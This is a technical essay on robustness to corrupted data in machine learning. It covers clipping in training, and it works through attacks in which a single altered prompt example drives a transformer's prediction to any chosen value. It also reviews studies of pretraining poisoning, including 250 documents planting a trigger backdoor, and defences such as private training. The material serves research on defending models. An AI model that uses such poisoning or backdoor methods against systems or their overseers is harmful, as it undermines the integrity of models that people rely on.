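Gradient clipping can improve a classifier even when nobody has deliberately corrupted the data. In *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) fine-tuned language models without computing gradients directly. Their method shifts all the weights in a random direction and then in the opposite one, measures the difference in each example's loss between the two, and clips each difference before averaging.

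On SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, clipping raised the test accuracy of RoBERTa, a small language model, from 80.9 per cent to about 83 per cent. The choice of threshold between 5 and 100 made little difference, as long as the learning rate was lowered in proportion as the threshold rose. When Gollapudi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30 per cent of the training examples, accuracy was 73.7 per cent with clipping and 68.1 per cent without.

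The advantage disappeared once half the labels were wrong. When fewer were wrong, the mislabelled examples had larger loss differences, so the algorithm clipped them more often than correctly labelled ones. With 70 per cent of labels wrong, it clipped both kinds about equally often.

Clipping improved accuracy, but at a threshold of 10 it also raised test loss from 0.45 to 0.70 and widened the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from about 2 to 14 percentage points. Clipping reduced the influence of ambiguous examples as well as mislabelled ones, and ambiguous examples normally help keep a model from becoming overconfident.

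Two other robust methods, clipping the batch average and limiting each example to a range set by the batch's ranked values, both reached 81.1 per cent on the original data, almost no improvement. With ordinary gradients, clipping each example's gradient raised the best accuracy only from 87.8 to 88.2 per cent in a single run. Most of the gain therefore seems specific to training with random nudges, where clipping also limits the extra noise from the random direction and allows larger steps.

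## Does clipping in pretraining protect against corrupted examples in the prompt?

Clipping in pretraining does not protect a head against corrupted examples in the prompts it receives later. It limits the damage that bad training prompts do to Γ, but even a head with perfect weights cannot discount a false example in a new prompt, so one altered pair can make it predict any number. NoisyHead clips only the training prompts, and the robustness theorem of Bonnerjee and colleagues assumes that the test prompt is clean.

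### One altered example can produce any prediction

The head predicts ⟨Γ, Z⟩. Writing out Z as an average over the prompt's L pairs gives

ŷ = (1/L) Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀv, with v = Γᵀx_query.

Each pair adds to the prediction a term proportional to the pair's response. An attacker can therefore move the prediction from ŷ to any target t by changing just one response by L(t − ŷ)/(xᵢᵀv).

In the small prompt with pairs (1, 3), (2, 4) and (−1, −1), Γ is 1/2 and the query is 5, so v is 2.5 and the prediction is 10. Changing the second pair to (2, 598) raises the prediction to 1,000, and so does changing it to (299, 4), which leaves the response unchanged. Some attacks need only ordinary values. For example, changing the second pair to (2, −2) lowers the prediction to 0.

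*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that this attack works at every stage of training. The theorem covers the linear head that Zhang and colleagues analysed, which learns only from clean prompts, so corrupted training data does not cause the failure. The attacker can draw the false pair's features from the usual distribution and choose the response, or fix any nonzero response and choose the features, so half of the pair can look normal. The attacker must know Γ, the query and the rest of the prompt.

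NoisyHead's projection and the ridge penalty both limit the size of Γ, and a smaller Γ means a smaller v. But halving v halves the effect of true responses as well as false ones, and the attacker can restore the original effect of a false response by doubling it.

### Clipping the prompt at test time

The obvious remedy is to clip the responses in the test prompt too. If every response lies between −C and C, changing one of them moves the prediction by at most

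2C‖xᵢ‖‖Γᵀx_query‖/L.

This bound also covers an attacker who replaces the whole pair, as long as ‖xᵢ‖ is also bounded. Bonnerjee and colleagues assume features of length 1, but an attacker could insert longer ones, so a defender would have to clip the features too.

In their simulation's setting, with 5 features, 500 pairs and C about 5.5, a well-trained head has Γ close to 5 times the identity matrix. One altered pair can then move the prediction by at most

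2 × 5.5 × 1 × 5/500 = 0.11,

while a typical answer has size 1. A threshold of 5.5 clips hardly any clean responses, so this protection costs almost nothing. Lowering the threshold to 2 would reduce the bound to 0.04, and would shrink clean predictions by about 5 per cent for a typical task.

The effects of altered pairs add up, so altering ten pairs, or 2 per cent of the prompt, could move the prediction by up to 1.1. An attacker who replaces ordinary pairs moves it about half as far, because an ordinary pair contributes little. The problem is worse in high dimensions, because a well-trained Γ is about d times the identity when the features have length 1. At d = 100 and the same C, altering one pair in a thousand gives the same bound of 1.1.

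Clipping the finished summary Z, as NoisyHead does in training, is a much weaker defence at test time, because one very large pair can still determine Z's direction. With G = 1 in the same setting, altering a single pair could produce any prediction between about −5 and 5. Clipping each pair before averaging prevents this.

### Attacks on nonlinear transformers

A nonlinear transformer could in principle learn to discount an implausible example. To test whether it does so by default, Anwar and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on clean regression prompts with 20 features and 40 pairs. The main model had eight layers. The attack picked some pairs at random, set their features or responses to zero, and then adjusted those values by gradient descent until the model's prediction approached the answer that an unrelated task vector would have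 given.

Anwar and colleagues found that changing the features of one pair was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target. When they changed only responses, they usually had to change several pairs. Changing both the features and the response of a pair worked slightly better than changing the features alone.

The formula for the linear head suggests why features are easier to attack than responses. With 20 features and 40 pairs, a typical attack on one response needs a value roughly 18 times the usual size, because the pair's features point in a random direction relative to v. An attacker who controls the features can line them up with v, and then needs a vector only about four times the usual length. The nonlinear models don't follow this formula, but Anwar and colleagues saw the same difference when they attacked ordinary least squares with a fixed amount of computation.

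Longer prompts helped when the number of altered pairs stayed the same, but made almost no difference when the proportion did. The test-time clipping bound has the same pattern, since k altered pairs in a prompt of length L can shift the prediction by at most an amount proportional to k/L.

Adding layers gave no consistent improvement. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, found that depth helps in a different setting. Their misleading examples are correctly labelled points that are very close to the query but just across the boundary between two classes. Deeper linear transformers take finer optimisation steps, which these examples disturb less. Clipping would not help against these examples, because neither their features nor their labels are unusual.

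Attackers who don't know the model have less control over its predictions. Anwar and colleagues computed attacks for a linear head and tried them on the GPT-2-style models. The attacks made the predictions much less accurate, but the predictions did not match the attacker's target. Attacks carried over well between models with three or six layers, but poorly between larger models that differed only in their random starting weights.

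### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training while still rewarding the right answer. Anwar and colleagues altered one or three pairs in each training prompt, using five gradient steps to find damaging values, and kept the query's true answer as the training target.

This greatly improved robustness, including against attacks not used in training. Models trained against attacks that altered three pairs also resisted attacks that altered seven, especially when the training attacks had changed features or whole pairs. Training against false features helped a lot against attacks on whole pairs but only modestly against false responses. Training against false responses gave only modest protection against the other attacks.

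Adversarial training against false responses reduced clean accuracy moderately, while the other kinds of adversarial training reduced it very little. Adding 100,000 adversarial steps to a model already trained for 500,000 ordinary steps worked about as well as training from scratch with 500,000 adversarial steps. These are experimental results on a simple task, so a stronger search might still find successful attacks.

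Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, offer a theoretical reason why training against a few altered examples can protect against more. They study a linear transformer on regression prompts, where the attacker can move the features of the last M examples by a distance of at most ε each. Their bound on the error under attack depends on

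√M_test / M_train,

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and at test time. If an attacker goes from 4 altered examples to 100, the trainer needs only five times as many as before to keep this ratio the same. Going from three altered examples to seven, as in Anwar and colleagues' test, raises it by about half.

Without the limit ε, the linear head remains vulnerable to the one-example attack no matter how it was trained, unless its weights are zero. Fu and colleagues argue that unlimited changes are unrealistic for text, where an attacker has to choose from a finite vocabulary, but numerical data has no such natural limit.

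A linear head also has few ways to become more robust, because training can only change Γ. Suppose Γ is a single number, clean summaries have variance 1, and the right weight is 1. If altered examples add independent noise of variance 1 to every training summary while the answers stay correct, the fitted weight falls to 1/2. This lowers the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5 on prompts with the same noise, but raises it from 0 to 0.25 on clean prompts. The head can become more robust only by becoming less sensitive to every prompt, while a nonlinear model can learn to treat altered examples differently.

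### A gate that filters out familiar outliers

Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that handles long inputs more cheaply, has a component that can do this. In *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the one-layer version is linear attention with an extra factor Gᵢ on each example's term:

Gᵢ = s(pᵢ) × Π_{j>i} (1 − s(pⱼ)).

Here pᵢ is the column holding xᵢ and yᵢ, s is a learned function with values between 0 and 1, and the product runs over all later columns, including the query. If every Gᵢ is 1, the formula reduces to linear attention. If s is near 0 for outliers and 1/2 for clean examples, the outliers add almost nothing to the sum, and the weights of the clean examples halve with each step away from the query.

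Li, Lu and colleagues prove that training can produce such a gate. Their task is to sort inputs into two classes, and each input combines a pattern that determines its class with an irrelevant one. In a fraction p_a of the training examples, an additional outlier pattern is present and the label is random. The query and its answer are always clean. After training, the model classifies new tasks accurately even if a fraction α of the examples in a test prompt contain outliers with arbitrary labels, provided that

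α < min(1, p_a × l_train/l_test),

where l_train and l_test are the numbers of examples in the prompts. In other words, a test prompt can have about as many outliers as a typical training prompt had. If p_a is 0.6 and test prompts are half as long as training prompts, almost every example can be an outlier, as long as enough clean ones remain.

The test outliers must also resemble the training outliers. Each must contain a combination of the training patterns whose coefficients add up to a positive number, and it must be at least as strong as the training outliers, up to a limit. The guarantee doesn't cover an example with a false label and no outlier pattern, so an attacker could avoid the gate by leaving the pattern out.

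For linear attention trained on the same prompts, the theory guarantees accuracy only when fewer than half of the examples are outliers. The guarantees for both models are sufficient conditions, so they don't prove that linear attention fails above that threshold. In experiments with 20 examples per prompt and p_a = 0.6, however, linear attention did fail above that threshold, while Mamba's error stayed below 1 per cent with close to 80 per cent outliers.

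The gate also creates a weakness, because it favours examples near the query. In the simple case above, the nearest three clean examples receive seven eighths of the total weight on examples in a long prompt. An unmarked false example next to the query would receive about half. Li, Lu and colleagues found a milder effect on film reviews, where six of the eight examples in each prompt contained an outlier phrase. Mamba's accuracy was 74.1 per cent with the outliers far from the query and 72.0 per cent with them next to it. Linear attention stayed at about 70 per cent in both cases.

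### Heavy-tailed noise and unfamiliar tasks

Transformers can also learn to handle extreme responses through ordinary training on noisy prompts. Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on regression prompts with various distributions of features, task vectors and noise. Their hardest test used Student-t noise with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance and regularly produces huge errors. Least squares and ridge regression stopped improving as prompts got longer, but the transformer kept improving. A linear head would have infinite expected squared error on these prompts because it averages the noisy responses.

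The paper gives the training loss in the noise experiments as absolute error in one place and squared error in another. Training on absolute error already reduces the influence of extreme answers, so if the paper used it, part of the advantage might come from the loss.

The other experiments suggest that the transformer does best when the data has a regularity that it can learn and the standard methods don't use. It clearly beat the standard methods on prompts of up to about 30 pairs when every entry of the task vector was positive, but only matched those methods when task vectors pointed in uniformly random directions. The noise was random, so Cao and colleagues' results give no guarantee against an attacker who picks the worst possible values.

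Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, give a bound for a different problem, in which the test tasks come from a different distribution than expected. They measure the change by the Wasserstein distance ρ, which is roughly how far one has to move the task vectors to turn one distribution into the other. For N examples, d features and attention heads of dimension m, the worst error exceeds the expected one by at most about

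C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N,

plus a term of order 1/N. By this bound, quadrupling the head dimension doubles the shift that a model can tolerate when the first term dominates.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. It treats a single linear-attention layer as if it solved a full ridge regression on every prompt, but the layer applies the same Γ to every prompt, so it can't compute the inverse that ridge regression needs. The paper's appendix describes the layer as taking one gradient step. The ridge formula also doesn't contain m, so the benefit of larger heads comes from a separate scaling assumption. The researchers checked the key derivations with the proof checker Lean, but this doesn't show that the assumptions describe the model.

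Even if the assumptions held, the bound would not cover false prompt examples, which can shift a ridge fit by any amount. The bound allows unusual task vectors, but only when the responses in each prompt are generated from the task vector plus ordinary noise.

*Bigger Is Safer* reports a qualitative test in which 21 language models classified text using prompts with some labels flipped. Models with less than 70 per cent accuracy on clean prompts showed almost no robustness, largely because the paper measures robustness by the share of flipped labels at which accuracy stays above 70 per cent.

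### Clean examples with an altered query

An attacker might alter the query instead of the examples. If u is the average of yᵢxᵢ, changing the query by δ changes the linear head's prediction by δᵀΓu, which is at most ‖δ‖‖Γu‖ in absolute value. The damage is therefore small if δ has to be small, and shrinking the weights in the most sensitive directions reduces it further.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, shows how well adversarial pretraining can work in this case. The task is to separate two Gaussian classes, the examples are clean, and the attacker can move the query by a limited distance. The best classifier has weights proportional to

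(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the inputs after multiplying each by its label of 1 or −1. The number τ plays the same role as a ridge penalty and grows with the attacker's allowed distance.

Kumano proves that a linear transformer with enough layers, pretrained on altered queries, approaches the lowest possible error under attack on new tasks. The gap to that minimum shrinks as 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of pretraining tasks and N the number of examples per prompt. The transformer needs at most as many layers as there are distinct variances among the directions that help tell the classes apart. If there are at least two such variances, ordinary pretraining leaves a gap even with unlimited tasks and examples. The theorem assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss, and that all tasks share the same μ and Σ up to a rotation.

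Adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Getting within a given gap of the best possible error can also take on the order of √d examples under attack, compared with one example without an attack. In tests with six-layer softmax transformers on the image dataset Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8 to 62.4 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0 to 74.6 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6 to 52.8 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 77.4 to 67.0 per cent.

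### Deliberate exposure and unnoticed corruption

Training on altered prompts can make a model more robust or ruin its weights, depending mainly on the answer the model learns to give. In adversarial pretraining, the trainer alters the examples or the query but keeps the correct answer as the target, so the loss is lowest for a model that answers correctly despite the alteration. When corruption goes unnoticed, the target may be wrong, and the model may learn to reproduce the attacker's answer.

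In the one-weight example, noisy summaries with correct answers lowered the weight from 1 to 1/2, which made the head less sensitive to altered examples. If an attacker also changes the answers to match the noisy summaries, the weight stays at 1 and the head still follows altered examples completely. A nonlinear model could even learn a backdoor from such data.

Clipping could also interfere with training a model on deliberately corrupted prompts. If all its training prompts are clipped, a nonlinear model never sees an extreme example and cannot learn to discount one, so its behaviour on an unclipped test prompt is hard to predict. A trainer who clips the example pairs in pretraining should apply the same thresholds at test time, and use adversarial training to handle corrupted examples that fall within those thresholds.

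## Do these results carry over to large language models?

The regression results carry over to large language models only partly, and mostly by analogy. Text, the transformer's internal layers and the usual loss already bound several quantities that NoisyHead has to clip, so a language model is more like the regression after clipping than before it. Text has no counterpart to the single enormous value that can ruin a ridge fit, but it can still be corrupted within the normal range, and a few hundred ordinary-sized documents can plant a backdoor.

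### What text and transformers already bound

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. VaultGemma, a Google model with a billion parameters, has about 256,000 tokens in its list. The model looks up a learned vector for each token. An attacker can choose which tokens appear but can't make one of them a million times larger, so clipping the inputs would remove nothing. Even the number 50,000,000 enters VaultGemma as separate digits.

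Normalisation layers limit the size of the values inside the network. VaultGemma's layers divide each vector by the root-mean-square of its entries, so a vector of 1,152 entries has a length of about 34 before a learned rescaling, whatever its original length. If such a layer normalised the columns of a regression prompt, recording every number ten times too large would make no difference. Softmax also helps, because it makes the output of attention a weighted average of vectors, which can't be longer than the longest of them. But softmax can still give one misleading token nearly all the weight.

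Neither operation limits the learned weights, whereas NoisyHead keeps them inside a ball of radius R. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes the nearest equivalent, which bounds the weight matrices of transformers with up to 145 million parameters. This limits the ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. A model with that ratio held below 10 predicted 21 per cent of tokens correctly on web text. Weights learned from corrupted data can also satisfy such a limit, so the limit alone isn't a defence against corrupted training data.

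### A different loss and a less orderly problem

Language models usually minimise −log p, the same loss as Menon and colleagues' classifiers, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If p falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the loss rises from 4.6 to 13.8, but the gradient with respect to the model's scores hardly changes, and its length never exceeds √2. Under squared error, the corresponding gradient is the residual, which can be arbitrarily large. Even with −log p, the gradient with respect to the weights can still become very large, because it also depends on all the layers between those weights and the scores.

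The other difference is that a language model's loss isn't convex. The earlier bound for clipping without noise relied on convexity to keep a gap between two sets of weights from widening. In a language model, a small difference early in training can grow, so limiting one example's effect on each step doesn't give a useful limit on its effect on the finished model.

The privacy guarantee doesn't need convexity, because it comes from adding up the privacy losses of the separate steps. Clipping could protect the head without noise in the regression, but this kind of guarantee requires noise in a language model.

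Lu and colleagues' experiments with softmax transformers don't settle how much these differences matter, because they used regression data rather than text.

### Clipping a batch and clipping each example

Most language-model training uses gradient clipping, which *GradPower* (2025) describes as a standard way to stabilise pretraining. Clipping normally applies to the average gradient of a whole batch, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.0 as the typical threshold τ. Private training instead clips each example's gradient before averaging.

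The table shows the gradient that the training step uses for a model with one weight, a clipping threshold of 1 and a batch of 100 examples. An ordinary example has a gradient of 1.

| Batch | No clipping | Whole batch clipped | Groups of ten clipped | Each example clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary examples | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 ordinary, one at −1,000 | −9.01 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 40 ordinary, 60 at −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

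In the second row, batch clipping shortens the step but leaves it pointing the wrong way, while clipping each example nearly restores the clean step. In the third row, every bad gradient is within the threshold, so no form of clipping helps.

In general, replacing one example can change a batch-clipped gradient by up to 2τ, regardless of batch size. With per-example clipping and a batch of B examples, the limit is 2τ/B. Batch clipping still confines the direct damage to steps that include the bad example, and a long run over fresh text may have only one such step.

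Large batches often don't fit in memory, so trainers process them in smaller groups and normally clip only the combined gradient. Clipping each group's gradient is a compromise between this and clipping every example's gradient. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) found that clipping each group could improve the training of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters with almost no extra computation, though they were studying naturally heavy-tailed gradients, not poisoning.

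Their per-example method isn't designed to stop an attacker either, because its threshold rises with an example's position in the batch. For one setting in their theory, the threshold for the last of 64 examples is 16 times the threshold for the first. An attacker who controlled the last example could shift the average 16 times as far as if every example had the first one's threshold.

Per-example clipping has also stayed rare because of the computing resources it needs. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* that current fast methods need extra memory proportional to the batch size times the smaller of T² and d², where T is the sequence length and d is the model's width. At VaultGemma's dimensions, that is about a million numbers per example. Their method uses less memory because it estimates the length of each gradient instead of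 computing it exactly. It matched the usual method's accuracy when they fine-tuned a billion-parameter model.

### How many documents does a backdoor need?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. The study was the largest published test of pretraining poisoning up to October 2025. The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

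A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

A ridge regression can show the same pattern. Suppose that a trigger feature equals 1 in k poisoned points and 0 in every clean point, and that each poisoned response is 1 higher than the other features predict. If the other weights stay fixed, the weight on the trigger becomes

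k/(k + λ),

where λ is the whole penalty. With λ = 50, 250 poisoned points give a weight of 0.83 whether there are a thousand clean points or a billion. The one-point backdoors that Peinemann and colleagues analysed also exploit a direction that clean data leave almost empty. But if the penalty grows with the dataset, as it does in the pretraining regressions of Lu and colleagues and of Bonnerjee and colleagues, the required k grows too. This explanation is an analogy, which the language-model experiments did not test.

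Some of the findings have no equivalent in ridge regression, because a ridge fit doesn't depend on the order of the data. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. Batch clipping might contribute to this, since it limits the length of a step however many poisoned examples the batch contains, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

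The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

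### When the share of poison matters

Backdoors affect rare inputs, while damage to a model's general quality seems to depend on the share of bad data. Halder and colleagues pretrained matched clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each token, on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and a is not a whole number. The exponent a changed with model size and training time.

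Their truncated ridge regression also produces fractional powers, which makes it the closest bridge between the two subjects. But the proposed cut-off in a language model is training time, not a clipping threshold. In a direction where the loss has curvature c, training for time T moves the weights by an amount proportional to

(1 − e^(−cT))/c.

When c is large, this is about 1/c, and when c is small, it is about T. With T = 1,000, a direction with c = 0.1 gives 10, but one with c = 0.0001 gives about 950 instead of the 10,000 it would eventually reach. Stopping at T therefore caps 1/c much as clipping caps a large response.

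Halder and colleagues measured the curvature of one model with 168 million parameters and found the heavy tail in 1/c that this argument requires. Simulations also confirmed the powers predicted for the ridge model. But they describe the claim that the same mechanism causes the power law in language models as a modelling hypothesis. The hypothesis also assumes that training stops near the time when two sources of error balance.

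Poison that shifts a model's preferences also has a larger effect when it makes up more of the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poison consisted of comments added to public discussions to favour one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001 per cent of the tokens raised the share of answers favouring that entity by 3.0 percentage points, and poisoning 0.1 per cent raised it by 18.6 points. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, left about 40 per cent of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15 per cent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

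### What private pretraining costs

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) shows that per-example clipping and noise are possible throughout pretraining. The researchers trained the model for 100,000 steps and needed large batches, of about 518,000 sequences each, to dilute the noise. At each step, they added noise to the summed gradient with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping threshold in every weight. Over a billion weights, that noise has a length of about 19,000 thresholds. Dividing by the batch size reduces it to 0.04 thresholds, whereas with a batch of 1,000 it would be 19 thresholds.

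The model was much less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of similar size, and its accuracy was closer to GPT-2's. The first three tests in the table measure science knowledge, common sense and trivia. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give average scores for the factual accuracy of generated text.

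| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy, AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Factual accuracy, science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used an older architecture and training recipe.

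Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorised training text and detected none, but they reported no poisoning test. The model's formal privacy guarantee, with ε = 2 and δ about 10⁻¹⁰, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Under Georgiev and Hopkins's bound, the guarantee no longer rules out any effect of poisoning once an attacker controls about 11 sequences. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study would fill about 410 sequences. VaultGemma's data pipeline could also sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately.

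### A direct test in fine-tuning

Private training can suppress a backdoor well beyond the range its formal guarantee covers. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to classify film reviews, using 67,349 training records. Some records contained a trigger word and a false label. The table shows how often the trigger then produced the attacker's label.

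| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned records, accuracy on clean reviews was 94.2 per cent at ε = 8 and 90.1 per cent at ε = 1. An ordinary model trained on clean data reached 95.8 per cent.

Waheed and colleagues say the pattern arises because privacy guarantees weaken for groups of records. That fits the direction of the results but not their size. For 67 records, the guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of up to e^67 at ε = 1 and e^536 at ε = 8. Neither limit is tight enough to guarantee useful protection, yet the two versions worked almost equally well. Clipping may therefore have provided most of the protection, as in the regression, but the experiment did not test clipping without noise.

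A text filter called ONION, which removes words that make a sentence improbable, kept the attack's success rate between 6.8 and 8.3 per cent at every poisoning rate, but lowered accuracy by about two points. The filter worked because the trigger was out of place in the reviews, and a trigger made of natural phrases might be harder to remove.

These results directly support the idea that clipping each example's gradient and adding noise can stop a small number of poisoned records. They don't show that this would stop 250 poisoned documents in pretraining. To test that, researchers would need to pretrain the same model on the same poisoned data with batch clipping, with per-example clipping alone, and with per-example clipping plus noise.
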